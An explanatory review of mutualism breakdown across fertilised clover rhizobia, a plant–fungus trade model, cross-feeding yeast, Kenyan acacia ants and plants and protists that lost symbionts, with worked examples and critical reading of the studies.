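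### What could have favoured worse rhizobia

The plots show that the fertiliser treatment changed the bacteria, but nitrogen also changed the plants growing there. Legumes declined and less light reached the plants that remained. At least four causes are therefore possible:

- A clover plant with plenty of soil nitrogen may reward good strains less, or penalise poor ones less.
- With fewer clover plants, rhizobia may live for more generations without any host to select among them.
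- Shaded clover has less carbon to give its rhizobia, which could weaken the advantage of being a good partner.
- Fertilised soil may favour bacteria that live well outside roots, and these may happen to carry worse symbiosis genes.

The first explanation is the most familiar, but when legumes cut back on nodules because nitrate is plentiful, poor strains don't necessarily benefit. *How do less-expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* describes a soybean experiment in which extra nitrate reduced the size of good and poor nodules, and the success of the bacteria in them, by the same proportion. Suppose a good nodule releases 100 bacteria and a poor one releases 40. If nitrate halves both numbers, the good strain still leaves two and a half times as many descendants. Models by West, Kiers and colleagues therefore predict that soil nitrogen has a negligible effect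 on the evolution of nitrogen fixation.

The models assume that plants still penalise moderately poor strains when soil nitrogen is available, but few studies have reported this. The soybean experiment also made nodules "poor" by changing the gas around them. A strain that inherently fixes less nitrogen might keep the resources it saves and reproduce more, and changing the gas may not have the same effect.

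Even if clover still favours good strains, its choice matters less when few rhizobia live in nodules, because a larger share of the bacteria's reproduction then takes place in the soil, where fixing nitrogen for a plant brings no reward. This would happen both when clover forms fewer nodules and when clover itself declines. Lau and colleagues mention reduced host density as a possible reason for the mixed results elsewhere, since fertiliser might lower partner quality only where it also makes legumes scarce.

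The Ontario experiment gives some evidence of selection in the soil. After only one season, strains from the fertilised plots gained more from fertiliser when growing in liquid without a plant. But these strains were also the better partners, so a strain can do well outside the root without helping its host less.

To separate the effects of nitrogen, shade and legume scarcity, researchers have to vary each one independently. According to GEMS, a research group that studies symbiosis, Mackenzie Caple did this in greenhouse containers with soil from the Michigan plots, using every combination of nitrogen, light and legume density. Caple's dissertation on the experiment, *Cooperation Under Changing Conditions*, does not single out one factor. Bedwell and colleagues still consider the cause in the field an open question. The possible contributors they list are weaker sanctions, the loss of clover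 to plants that make better use of soil nitrogen, and competition among rhizobia.

### Effects on soil nitrogen and other plants

Worse rhizobia could also affect neighbouring plants, because clover that receives less nitrogen from its nodules has to take more from the soil. To test this, Lau and colleagues planted 180 large pots (mesocosms) with the same mixture of ten species: three clovers, four grasses and three other broad-leaved herbs. They added rhizobia from fertilised plots to 72 pots and rhizobia from unfertilised plots to another 72, and left 36 without rhizobia. Each pot that received rhizobia got three strains from a single plot. The plants grew for 10 weeks in potting mix with little nitrogen.

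Pots with strains from fertilised plots had about 10% less ammonium, a form of nitrogen that plants can use, than pots with strains from unfertilised plots. Clover leaves also contained less nitrogen, and nitrogen isotope measurements suggested that the bacteria had fixed less of it.

Lau and colleagues conclude that the evolution of the rhizobia affected soil nitrogen at least as strongly as leaving rhizobia out, but this depends on how one measures the effect. Pots with no added rhizobia had 25% less ammonium than pots with strains from unfertilised plots, a larger drop than the 10% associated with the evolution of the rhizobia. They base their conclusion on the share of variation that each difference explained, which was 4.6% for the evolution of the rhizobia and 2% for their absence. That share depends on the size of the change, how variable the pots were and how many were in each group.

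"Absence" is also too strong a word, because some rhizobia probably spread into the pots that were meant to have none. The study's data release, *Contemporary evolution rivals the effects of rhizobium abundance on soil nitrogen availability* (Lau, Hammond and Schmidt, 2023), describes the comparison as one with substantially reduced rhizobium numbers.

The effects on the plants were smaller and less consistent. With strains from fertilised plots, broad-leaved herbs other than clover weighed 27% more and grasses 4% more, perhaps because the clover competed less well. Species diversity and total plant weight did not change detectably. Neither did clover weight, although clover plants grown alone had weighed 17–30% less with strains from fertilised plots. Crowded roots may have limited growth in every pot, and stray rhizobia may have reduced the difference between treatments. It is also possible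 that partner quality really does matter less to clover in a mixed community.

### Less beneficial or parasitic

The 17–30% figure compares two sets of rhizobia with each other. Whether the worse set harms clover also depends on how well clover grows without rhizobia. For example, if a plant weighs 10 grams with a good strain, it would weigh between 7 and 8.3 grams with a strain from a fertilised plot. If the same plant would weigh 4 grams without rhizobia, both strains help it. If it would weigh 9 grams without them, the strain from the fertilised plot is a parasite in that setting.

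The available evidence favours "less beneficial" when soil nitrogen is scarce. In Bedwell and colleagues' experiment, clover that formed nodules grew larger than clover that did not, and they suggest that adding even low-quality rhizobia might improve growth. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison with uninoculated plants, since vigorous seedlings may also be more likely to form nodules. The mesocosm results are inconclusive because clover weighed only about 6% more with added rhizobia than without, which was not a significant difference, and the stray bacteria make this baseline unreliable.

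Simonsen and colleagues had a much clearer baseline for black medick. None of their 36 uninoculated plants flowered, and before harvest these plants averaged 5.7 leaves, compared with 26.8 on inoculated plants. Rhizobia clearly helped these plants, but these strains had not declined. Strains can also stop benefiting their hosts entirely. In *Recurrent mutualism breakdown events in a legume rhizobia metapopulation*, Gano-Cohen and colleagues (2020) identified six strains that formed nodules on a wild legume but did not improve its growth through nitrogen fixation. That study did not involve fertiliser.

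According to the LTER Network, Lau and Heath thought the rhizobia in the fertilised plots might keep getting worse and eventually become parasitic. The soil tests show no obvious further worsening. Clover lost more than half its biomass with soil from the fertilised plots in the early experiment and 55% with soil from 2022, though the methods were not identical.

All these tests of the Michigan rhizobia used plants with little nitrogen. In the fertilised plots, the difference between good and poor strains may hardly matter. Lau and colleagues cite an experiment by Regus and colleagues (2017) on another legume, in which the difference in benefit between strains was greatest at low nitrogen and disappeared at high nitrogen. In the fertilised plots, having any nodules at all may do clover more harm than good, but tests at low nitrogen cannot show whether it does.

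### Whether the rhizobia recover

If poor partners do little harm while the soil is rich, the main loss to clover would come after fertilising stops. The plants would again need nitrogen from their rhizobia, but the rhizobia would be less able to supply it. How long this lasts depends on how quickly better strains return. Researchers cannot measure that in the Michigan plots while they continue to fertilise them.

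There are reasons to expect some recovery. Lau and colleagues point out that the fertilised plots still contained strains of widely varying quality, so selection could favour the better ones. Symbiosis plasmids also move between bacteria, so a good plasmid could spread into strains already common in the soil. If the good types had disappeared from a plot, recovery would depend on them arriving from elsewhere or evolving again.

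Better plasmids would not be enough if clover's main partner remained scarce. Bedwell and colleagues suggest that adding this partner back might help, but other rhizobia could keep outcompeting it in soil changed by 33 years of fertiliser. If the rhizobia became worse partners because clover was rare, they may not improve until clover is common again, and poor rhizobia could slow clover's return.

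Caple also tested in the greenhouse whether the decline reverses when fertilising stops. A field test would require stopping fertiliser on some of the long-treated plots, continuing it on others, and comparing strains from both over several years. It would also require counting the rhizobia and recording how much clover had returned, because the bacteria could regain their quality but remain too rare to help most plants.

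## A trade model and a yeast experiment in which need is varied directly

In field studies like the Michigan clover plots, it is hard to change a host's need for its partner without changing other things too. A mathematical model of a plant and a fungus and a laboratory experiment with yeast avoid this problem because researchers can set each partner's need directly.

### One plant and one fungus

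Grasso, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, modelled a plant and a fungus that grow together over ten time steps. Both need carbon and phosphorus. In each step, the plant gathers an amount of carbon equal to its own biomass, and the fungus gathers an amount of phosphorus equal to its own. Each gathers less of the other nutrient. They then trade, and each grows by the amount of whichever nutrient it has less of, following the law of the minimum:

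plant: Xₙ₊₁ = Xₙ + min(αXₙ + εYₙ, (1 − γ)Xₙ)

fungus: Yₙ₊₁ = Yₙ + min((1 − ε)Yₙ, βYₙ + γXₙ)

- X and Y are the biomass of the plant and the fungus. Both start at 1.
- α is the phosphorus that the plant takes up by itself, per unit of its biomass. It runs from 0 to 1, and either richer soil or better roots can raise it.
- β is the carbon that the fungus takes up by itself, on the same scale. It is 0 for arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, which get all their carbon from plants.
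- γ is the share of its carbon that the plant gives to the fungus.
- ε is the share of its phosphorus that the fungus gives to the plant.

"Min" means the smaller of the two quantities in brackets, which for the plant are its phosphorus and its remaining carbon. The plant needs the fungus less as α rises. At α = 1, the plant gathers as much phosphorus as carbon, so the fungus has nothing useful to add.

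Suppose β is 0 and each partner gives 40% of what it gathers. In the first step, a plant with α = 0.1 gathers 0.1 units of phosphorus and receives 0.4, so it has 0.5 units of phosphorus and 0.6 of carbon. It grows by 0.5, compared with 0.1 without trade. A plant with α = 0.9 has 1.3 units of phosphorus after the same trade, but 0.6 of carbon. It grows by 0.6, compared with 0.9 without trade.

| Plant's own phosphorus uptake (α) | Growth without trade | Growth with trade | Effect of trade |
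|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

These figures were calculated from the paper's equations; Grasso and colleagues do not report them. The same exchange goes from helping the plant to harming it at α = 0.6, because a plant that gives away 40% of its carbon cannot grow by more than 0.6. The fungus gains in every row, because it grows by 0.4 and could not grow at all without the plant.

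The differences compound over the ten steps. By the same arithmetic, the plant with α = 0.1 ends with a biomass of 44 if it trades and 2.6 if it does not. The plant with α = 0.9 ends with 110 if it trades and 613 if it does not. The fungus does better with the plant it harms, reaching 74 with the second plant and 39 with the first.

However, the second plant loses only because it gives so much carbon. If it gave 5% instead of 40%, it would end with about 743, more than it could reach alone. A nearly self-sufficient plant can still gain from a fungus, but when α = 0.9, it gains only if it gives less than 10% of its carbon.

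### What happened when the shares could evolve

Grasso and colleagues next simulated populations of plants and fungi in which the shares γ and ε evolved for up to 2,000 generations. The shares could become negative, which meant that a plant took carbon from its fungus or a fungus took phosphorus from its plant. They ran separate simulations for 231 combinations of α and β, which stayed fixed during each run. They called an exchange mutualistic if both partners grew more than they would with no exchange.

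| Outcome | Share of the 231 combinations | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Stable mutualism | 66% | Always where α and β were both 0.75 or lower |
| Stable mixture of mutualism and parasitism | 8% | Often where α or β was above 0.8 |
| No stable exchange | 25% | Always where α or β was 0.95 or higher |

In the mixed outcome, some individuals benefited from the exchange while others lost, and the average alternated between mutualism and parasitism. No stable outcome was purely parasitic. Many simulations passed through a parasitic phase but went on to mutualism or extinction.

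The percentages depend on which combinations the researchers chose to test, so they do not estimate how common each outcome is in nature. Only 21 of the 231 combinations had β = 0, the value that describes arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi today. The test of stability was also lenient, since an exchange passed if just one of 36 simulations that started there stayed there for 500 generations. In 12% of the combinations, usually with α or β at 0.85 or more, some simulations drifted out of the stable range by chance and ended in extinction.

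In an earlier version of the model, some parasitic relationships became stable competition, in which both partners do worse than they would without the exchange (*A growth feedback model with limiting resources*, a 2023 conference abstract by the same team). The 2025 paper found no stable competition, so the earlier result may depend on details of the simulation.

### Why mutualism lasted without punishment

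Mutualism often lasted in this model even though the plants and fungi had no sanctions or other protection against cheats, which many biologists expect mutualism to need. It lasted because each individual kept the same partner for life. If a plant fed its fungus well, the fungus grew larger and later supplied the plant with more phosphorus.

For example, the plant with α = 0.1 gains nothing at any step by giving 10% of its carbon instead of 40%. It still grows by 0.5 in the first step, because phosphorus limits its growth and it cannot use the carbon it keeps. But its fungus grows less and brings less phosphorus in later steps, so after ten steps the plant has a biomass of about 15 instead of 44.

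A plant with high α, by contrast, has plenty of phosphorus, so carbon limits its growth and giving any away slows that growth. The range of exchanges that benefit both partners therefore narrows as α rises. This probably helps to explain why no stable exchange survived at an α of 0.95, where chance changes in the shares could easily move a pair outside that range.

Feedback can also be destructive when both partners have negative shares. A plant then takes carbon it doesn't need from its fungus. This still helps the plant, because a smaller fungus can take less phosphorus from it. The individuals that do the most damage grow better than their rivals and leave more offspring, so the damage increases each generation until one or both populations die out. Biologists call this Darwinian extinction because natural selection causes it.

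The model is also a reason to be careful about judging a partner by how much it supplies. The plant with α = 0.9 received phosphorus it could not use, so a fungus that gave less would have done it no harm. Grasso and colleagues found that the exchange that brought an organism the most nutrients was best for its growth only when the organism depended heavily on its partner.

### Partners that cannot leave

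The model's most important omission is choice among partners. Real plants usually carry several fungi, and a fungus can live on several plants. A plant that gives little might then benefit from a fungus that its neighbours feed, which would weaken the feedback that kept mutualism stable in the model. Grasso and colleagues acknowledge that allowing several partners could make mutualism less stable or parasitism more stable.

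The organisms also cannot end a harmful partnership. In the 25% of combinations without a stable exchange, one or both populations died out. Grasso and colleagues suggest that an option to leave might have prevented this. In nature, a plant that can gather all its own phosphorus might stop forming the partnership, as some plant lineages have done, so the result doesn't show that self-sufficient partners destroy each other outside the model.

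Halloway, Heath and McNickle (2022), in *When does mutualism offer a competitive advantage?*, modelled plants that do have this option. In the simplest version, two plants grow side by side, and each either has a microbial partner or lives without one. A partner brings nutrients worth B and costs the plant c. If both plants have partners, they share the nutrients and get B/2 each. Natural selection then has three possible results:

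- If B/2 is greater than c, every plant ends up with a partner.
- If B is less than c, no plant does.
- If c lies between B/2 and B, the two types coexist, and the fraction with partners is 2(1 − c/B).

In this model, the partnership becomes rarer as its benefit, B, falls. If c is 3, all plants have partners when B is 8, half do when B is 4, and none do when B is 2.

The model is less useful for predicting the effect of fertiliser, because it assumes that plants with and without partners benefit equally from nutrients in the soil. Fertiliser therefore makes no difference in the model unless it also lowers B, an effect the model does not include. Halloway and colleagues note that this result conflicts with studies in which added nitrogen reduced mutualism.

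### Two yeast strains that feed each other

Hoek, Axelrod and colleagues (2016), in *Resource Availability Modulates the Cooperative and Competitive Nature*, varied how much two engineered strains of yeast needed each other. One strain makes excess leucine but cannot make tryptophan, and the other does the reverse. Each leaks its excess into the surrounding liquid, where the other can use it.

The researchers reduced both strains' need for each other by adding the two amino acids to the liquid. They tested 16 concentrations, always with eight times as much leucine as tryptophan, which is roughly the ratio inside cells. Each day they moved a tenth of the culture into fresh liquid, so a strain had to multiply tenfold a day to maintain its numbers. They then compared each strain's numbers when it grew with the other strain and when it grew alone.

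| Tryptophan / leucine supplied (micromoles per litre) | Relationship | Population outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None or very little | Failed mutualism | Both strains died out, even together |
| 1 / 8 | Obligate mutualism | The strains survived only together |
| Between 1 / 8 and 8 / 64 | Obligate for one strain | One strain could survive alone and the other could not |
| 8 / 64 | Facultative mutualism | Each survived alone but did better in company |
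| Between 8 / 64 and 32 / 256 | Parasitism | The tryptophan producer gained and the leucine producer lost |
| 32 / 256 | Boundary of parasitism and competition | The leucine producer lost and the other was little affected |
| Above 32 / 256 | Competition | Both persisted, but each did worse than it would alone |
| Highest concentrations, up to 200 / 1,600 | Competitive exclusion | The leucine producer displaced the other strain |

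The mutualism failed at both ends of the range. With no amino acids supplied, the strains needed each other most, but neither leaked enough to sustain the other. Even at 1 / 8, cultures died out if they began with too few cells or too many of one strain. The others quickly reached equal numbers of each strain and then grew slowly to their final size. So strong need makes a partnership valuable, but the partner may still be unable to meet that need.

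The leucine producer was the first strain to become independent. Alone, it needed at least 2 micromoles of tryptophan to survive, while the tryptophan producer needed 32 of leucine, which in these mixtures came with 4 of tryptophan. The leucine producer was also the first to be harmed by the partnership, but at the highest concentrations it outcompeted the other strain. Hoek and colleagues propose that it contributed more than it received, which put it at a disadvantage while amino acids were fairly scarce, but that its faster growth mattered more once they were abundant. They measured the difference in growth, about 7.5%, but inferred the unequal contributions from the tryptophan producer's dominance at lower concentrations.

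The final exclusion was probably a projection. Some cultures had not settled after seven days, so the researchers estimated their final numbers from each strain's growth rate. A strain with a 7.5% disadvantage that began as half the population would still make up roughly a quarter of it after a week.

### Why the yeasts became competitors

The two strains share almost all their other requirements, so they competed for food at every concentration. At low concentrations, the amino acids they gave each other outweighed this competition. Hoek and colleagues described the balance with a simple model, in which each cell of the leucine producer grows at a rate of

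r × (Y + a) / (Y + a + κ) × (1 − X − Y)

before subtracting the cells lost when the culture is diluted. X is the leucine producer and Y its partner, both as fractions of the largest population that the liquid can support. The supplied amino acids are a, r is the strain's maximum growth rate, and κ, set at 0.12, determines how quickly extra amino acids stop helping. The equation for the other strain has the same form, but it counts the leucine producer's contribution double.

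The middle term represents the amino acids available, and the last term represents competition. Suppose the partner makes up a fifth of the maximum population (Y = 0.2). With no amino acids supplied, its presence raises the middle term from 0 to 0.63. At a = 0.9, where the model predicts exclusion, its presence raises that term only from 0.88 to 0.90. The partner uses up a fifth of the capacity in both cases. It can therefore become harmful without changing its behavior, because its help loses value while the competition remains.

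A strain that seems unaffected by its partner may therefore be receiving help and facing competition that cancel out. Ansari, Sambamoorthy and colleagues (2026), in *Quartet*, developed a way to use growth rates to estimate each effect separately. They applied it mainly to simulated pairs of mouth bacteria and found that a weak net effect could result from strong help offset by strong competition. This may explain why the tryptophan producer's partner appeared to make little difference at 32 / 256.

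When two organisms share fewer requirements, one should be less likely to exclude the other. When Hoek and colleagues reduced the overlap in requirements in their model, the strains remained mutualists over a wider range of conditions and some of the harmful relationships disappeared. In MIT News' *A mutual breakdown*, Jeff Gore, who led the team, also suggests that this overlap influences how far a pair moves towards parasitism when conditions improve. Plants and mycorrhizal fungi share far fewer requirements than two strains of yeast do, though they can still compete for nitrogen.

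### What evolution could add

Hoek and colleagues measured changes in population size, not evolution. Their simulations suggest that when amino acids are plentiful, a strain that produced no surplus of either one could invade, because it would not use resources to produce for others. The partnership could then deteriorate further than it did in the week-long experiment.

Experiments with other microbes support this. *Strengthen or Weaken* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a review of how such exchanges evolve, describes work by Murillo-Roos and colleagues in which selection favoured nutrient exchange in a poor environment and acted against it in a rich one. Communities that had evolved in the rich environment grew less well when moved to the poor one. This resembles what happened to the rhizobia in Michigan.

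Adaptations to a partner can also become a disadvantage once the partner is no longer needed. Scarinci, Ariens and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced metabolic entanglement emerges during the evolution of an interkingdom microbial community*, paired *E. coli* bacteria that needed the amino acid histidine with yeast that needed arginine. After about 50 generations of feeding each other, both had evolved to grow much better together. The evolved strains outcompeted their ancestors when they had to rely on each other, but lost to them when the researchers supplied both amino acids.

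One of the bacterial mutations helps explain this. It switched off a gene that limits arginine production, so the bacteria released more arginine for the yeast. It spread mainly because it also seems to help the bacteria take up histidine, which they needed from the yeast. When histidine was freely supplied, that advantage disappeared, and bacteria with the mutation grew more slowly than those without it.

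### Harm, competition or collapse

Grasso and colleagues ran a separate simulation of the plant model for each combination of α and β, and Hoek and colleagues started a separate yeast culture at each concentration, so neither study followed a single partnership while need fell. The results show which relationships are possible at each level of need, but not how well a partnership adapted to strong need would cope if that need fell.

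In the plant model, more independence led to harm only if the plant kept giving too much. When evolution could adjust the shares, mutualism usually survived until one partner could meet most of its own needs. The yeasts could not adjust their shares during the experiment and also had to share their food, so greater independence led first to parasitism and then to competition. The model could not produce competition over food because it gave the plant and the fungus unlimited supplies.

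In the plant model, the mutualism collapsed because the partners could not separate, whereas at the highest concentrations in the yeast experiment it collapsed because one strain outgrew the other. Both yeast strains could live alone at those concentrations, but the weaker one was still on course to die out.

Hoek and colleagues reduced both strains' need for each other at the same time, but sometimes only one partner becomes independent. *Modeling microbial cross-feeding at intermediate scale portrays community dynamics and species coexistence* describes simulations of two bacterial strains, one of which needs leucine and the other lysine. Supplying leucine ended the first strain's need for the second and could drive the second strain out. Luo and colleagues describe a similar result in living bacteria. Melero-Jiménez and colleagues grew two interdependent strains of *E. coli* under chemical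 stress. Only one survived, after mutations allowed it to grow without the amino acid its partner supplied.

A partner that remains dependent can therefore lose everything when the other becomes independent. But the fungus in the worked example did better with the plant that needed it less, because that plant grew larger and still gave the fungus 40% of its carbon.

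## Hosts that changed partners or gave them up

In Kenya, ecologists reduced a tree's need for its ant partners by fencing out the large animals that eat the tree. The ants supply defence rather than nutrients.

### Acacias behind fences

The whistling-thorn acacia (*Acacia drepanolobium*) is the main tree on clay soils across much of upland East Africa. It houses ants in hollow, swollen thorns and feeds them nectar from glands near the bases of its leaves. Some of the ants attack animals that browse on the tree, including elephants.

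Palmer, Stanton and colleagues (2008), in *Breakdown of an Ant-Plant Mutualism Follows the Loss of Large Herbivores*, compared 12 four-hectare plots. Fences had kept wild herbivores heavier than 15 kilograms out of six plots since 1995, while the other six were open to all wildlife. By 2005, trees in the fenced plots had fewer working nectar glands and fewer swollen thorns. The trees were an estimated 47 to 70 years old, so they had grown up with large herbivores and must have reduced these rewards for ants within their lifetimes.

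Four ant species compete for the trees, and they differ in how much they use the nectar and thorns:

| Ant | Usual share of trees | Defence of the tree | Use of nectar and thorns | Share of trees in fenced plots compared with open plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Crematogaster mimosae* | 52% | Aggressive | Drinks nectar, nests only in swollen thorns | More than 30% lower |
| *Crematogaster sjostedti* | 16% | Less aggressive | Hardly uses either, nests in holes made by beetle larvae | Twice as high |
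| *Crematogaster nigriceps* | 15% | Effective, but prunes the tree's buds | Drinks nectar, nests in swollen thorns | No significant difference |
| *Tetraponera penzigi* | 17% | Intermediate | Destroys the nectar glands, nests in swollen thorns | No significant difference |

*C. mimosae* lost the most. Its colonies were 47% smaller in the fenced plots, and *C. sjostedti*, a worse partner for the trees, replaced it as the most common ant. *C. mimosae* also did less for the trees it kept. When researchers disturbed a tree, half as many workers came out to defend it. The ants also tended scale insects, which harm the tree by feeding on its sap and give the ants honeydew, on 19.4% of branches instead of 9.7%. Neither the spread of *C. sjostedti* nor the change in how *C. mimosae* treated its trees required the ants to evolve.

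*C. nigriceps* also depends on nectar and thorns, but its trees hardly reduced either. Palmer and colleagues suggest that the ant's pruning has the same effect on the tree as browsing, so the tree keeps producing rewards even when no large animals are eating it.

### Why the trees did worse

A tree that no longer needs defending should benefit from giving ants fewer rewards, but it cannot choose which ants live on it, and reducing the rewards weakened the species that depended on them. Palmer explained in Mongabay's *disappearance of elephants giraffes causes ecological chain reaction* (2008) that these ants starve, grow weak and lose out to their competitors. *C. sjostedti* lost little because it gets much of its food by hunting insects and other small animals. Prey was no more abundant in the fenced plots, so it did not gain from extra food there.

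Over eight years, Palmer and colleagues followed more than 1,750 marked trees. Those occupied by *C. sjostedti* grew markedly more slowly than trees with the other ants, and twice as many died, probably because *C. sjostedti* encourages the wood-boring beetles whose larvae make its nest holes. When researchers removed the ant from some trees, those trees had 77% fewer beetle attacks over the next 18 months than trees that kept their colonies.

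This is good evidence that *C. sjostedti* harms the trees, but it doesn't show how much the fences harmed them overall. The growth and survival figures compare trees with different ants, not fenced plots with open ones. *C. sjostedti* also tends to live in large, old trees, which might die sooner anyway. Most trees in the fenced plots still had other ants. For example, if 1% of trees with other ants and 2% of trees with *C. sjostedti* died each year, the spread of *C. sjostedti* from 16% to 32% of trees would raise the average death rate from 1.16% to 1.32%, an increase of about 14%. The fenced trees also avoided damage from large browsers, which could offset some or all of this loss.

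Some of the threat also remained. Goheen and colleagues (2018) reviewed three long-running experiments at the same research centre and found that other herbivores, including rodents, can partly compensate for the loss of large ones.

In a later experiment on the same tree species, researchers kept each ant species off some trees for four and a half years. Trees without any one of the three *Crematogaster* species grew more, reproduced more, or both, even though two of those species had been reducing damage by herbivores. For an acacia behind a fence, having no ants might therefore be better than having any of these three. But four and a half years is a short part of an acacia's life and may not include the worst elephant attacks.

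The trees are much worse off when they lose their defenders while elephants are still around. The invasive big-headed ant has spread through parts of Laikipia, the region where the experiment is. Riginos, Karande and colleagues (2014) found in *Disruption of a protective ant-plant mutualism by an invasive ant* that elephants did more damage to trees where the big-headed ant had disrupted the partnership. According to *Mutualism disruption by an invasive ant reduces carbon fixation*, trees invaded at least five years earlier carried out 69% less photosynthesis during important growing seasons. The ants and browsing animals together caused this loss. Recently invaded trees showed only minor leaf changes, so much of the damage came later.

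If large herbivores returned to the fenced plots, trees with *C. sjostedti* would have a poorer defender against them. The trees themselves can respond to browsing again, since earlier experiments in the fenced plots induced them to regrow their ordinary defensive thorns. To find out whether *C. mimosae* would win back its trees, researchers would have to open some of the fenced plots and follow the ants for several years. UC Davis' *Kenya Long-term Exposure Experiment (KLEE)* describes the experiment as still running, with 54 fertilised plots added in 2024.

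### Routes out of a mutualism

The acacias changed partners but never stopped housing ants. Sachs and Simms (2006), in *Pathways to mutualism breakdown*, were concerned with more permanent changes. They described three routes by which a mutualism can break down over evolutionary time:

- One partner evolves into a parasite.
- One partner abandons the other and lives independently.
- One or both partners go extinct.

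Theorists had concentrated on the first route, but Sachs and Simms found relatively few cases of it in evolutionary trees and more cases of a return to independence. *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown* later reported a similar pattern in bacteria, which rarely stop being mutualists and, when they do, are more likely to become free-living than parasitic. Extinctions are harder to count, because a lineage that died out may leave no trace in a tree built from living species.

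The later list in *Mutualisms in a changing world* also includes switches to new partners.

### Plants that lost mycorrhizal fungi

*Symbiont switching* looked for switching and abandonment in 3,736 species of seed plants. The researchers recorded whether each species associates with arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, then used a family tree to estimate when lineages had lost the association. Repeating the analysis on 100 versions of the tree gave a median of 25.4 losses, with a standard deviation of 7.7. The ancestors of seed plants almost certainly had the fungi, and most lineages have kept them for more than 350 million years.

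The researchers then recorded which species had an alternative. They found that 820 species had other symbionts, such as the ectomycorrhizal fungi of pines or bacteria that fix nitrogen, and 109 had ways to get nutrients without a symbiont, by trapping insects, parasitising other plants or growing dense clusters of fine roots.

These counts do not show how often an alternative replaced the fungi, because some plants have both, as legumes commonly do with mycorrhizal fungi and rhizobia. The study therefore tested whether losing the fungi and having an alternative had evolved together. A model that linked the two fitted better than one that treated them as independent, by 429 points on a standard scale for comparing models. Statisticians usually consider a difference of 10 points decisive.

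The model also estimated how long each combination tends to last:

| Arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi | Alternative | How long the combination lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Absent | Stable, and the original state of seed plants |
| Present | Present | Less stable |
| Absent | Present | Stable |
| Absent | Absent | Unstable, with every case less than 30 million years old |

In most of the roughly 25 losses, the plants have an alternative to the original fungi, though the study does not give an exact number. Pines switched to ectomycorrhizal fungi more than 200 million years ago and never returned. Plants with neither the original fungi nor a known alternative, including some in the cabbage order, all lost the fungi more recently. Such plants may usually regain the fungi or go extinct. Some may also have partners that biologists have not yet found, since one member of the cabbage family gets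 phosphorus from a fungus of a different group.

The conclusions barely changed when the researchers assumed that a quarter of the reports that the fungi were present, and a quarter of the reports that they were absent, were wrong. A bigger limitation is that the 3,736 species provide only about 25 independent losses, because related species inherited the same loss from a common ancestor. The study also counted only lasting losses and deliberately left out temporary breakdowns in rich soil, so it cannot predict whether fertilised crops will eventually abandon their fungi.

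Many of the alternatives evolved in poor soil. Cluster roots help plants in soil with extremely little phosphorus, carnivorous plants live in nutrient-poor swamps, and the fungi of heathers suit poor heathland. Plants in these places still badly needed nutrients, but they probably had a better way to get them than through arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi. A host can need a partner less because the resource becomes plentiful or because the host finds a better source, and better sources seem to have contributed a lot to the permanent losses.

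### A cell that lost its mitochondria

Eukaryotes are organisms with complex cells, including plants, animals and fungi. Nearly all eukaryotic cells contain mitochondria, compartments that descend from bacteria that came to live inside another cell. Mitochondria are best known for using oxygen to release energy. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in animal guts, where oxygen is scarce, was the first eukaryote found without mitochondria.

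Scarce oxygen alone does not explain the loss. The gut parasite *Giardia* still has reduced mitochondria, even though it makes all its ATP, the molecule that carries energy within cells, outside them. The usual explanation is that mitochondria also begin assembling iron–sulphur clusters, small groups of atoms that many essential proteins need.

Karnkowska, Vacek and colleagues (2016), in *A Eukaryote without a Mitochondrial Organelle*, found that *Monocercomonoides* has none of the genes for the mitochondrial pathway that assembles iron-sulfur clusters. Instead it has genes for another pathway, SUF, which an ancestor acquired from bacteria. The SUF proteins seem to work in the main body of the cell, so the cell no longer needs a mitochondrion to assemble the clusters. The evidence for their location is indirect. Researchers could not test the proteins in *Monocercomonoides* itself, so they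 put them into yeast and a related parasite, where they stayed outside the mitochondria or their equivalent.

It is hard to prove that a cell has no mitochondria. Microscopists had never seen any in *Monocercomonoides*, but as *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* notes, they had often overlooked reduced ones in other species. Karnkowska and colleagues searched the genome for the proteins that mitochondria use to import other proteins, exchange chemicals and build iron–sulphur clusters, and found none. As a check, they looked for proteins of the Golgi complex, another compartment nobody had seen in these cells, and found many. Their methods could therefore detect a compartment that microscopists had missed.

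*High quality genome assembly of the amitochondriate eukaryote Monocercomonoides exilis* (Treitli, Peña-Diaz and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 1.5% of the first genome sequence consisted of unknown bases. Those gaps could hide a gene or two, but probably not every gene for a mitochondrion. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* also found no mitochondria in two other members of the same group, the oxymonads, which makes gaps in one genome an even less likely explanation for the missing genes. It dates the loss to about 100 million years ago, when the group diversified.

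The SUF genes probably arrived before the mitochondria disappeared. *Paratrimastix*, a close relative outside the oxymonads, has both the SUF genes and a reduced mitochondrion. The simplest explanation is that their common ancestor acquired the genes, and only the oxymonads later lost the organelle. *On the Origin of Iron/Sulfur Cluster Biosynthesis in Eukaryotes* reports parts of the same system in six other closely related species, which supports an early arrival.

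Acquiring SUF genes was not enough for *Paratrimastix* to lose its organelle, perhaps because the organelle still does something else for it. Stairs and colleagues (2014) found that another single-celled organism, *Pygsuia*, acquired a SUF system from archaea (microbes distinct from bacteria). *Pygsuia* still needs its reduced mitochondrion because the replacement system works inside it.

Losing a mitochondrion differs from losing an ant or fungal partner because a mitochondrion is no longer a separate organism. It cannot live outside the cell or move to another host. But the case shows that a host can lose most of its need for a former partner and still keep it for one remaining function.

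### What each host could do

The acacia could only reduce what it gave its ants. Whether giving less helps a host depends on what takes the old partner's place, and the acacia's ants often gave way to a species that needed little from the tree and damaged its wood. This resembles Johnson's 1993 hypothesis that fertilised soil favours less helpful fungi, but the evidence is clearer for the ants than for prairie fungi.

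Many plants can also exclude a partner they don't need, although roots often do so incompletely. A plant that excludes a partner can take it back if conditions change. Lineages that lost arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi for good no longer have that option, and the losses that lasted longest were in plants with another symbiont or another way to get nutrients. Oxymonads lost the mitochondrion and now do for themselves what it used to do. In the trade model, however, partners without a stable exchange could not leave, and one or both died out.

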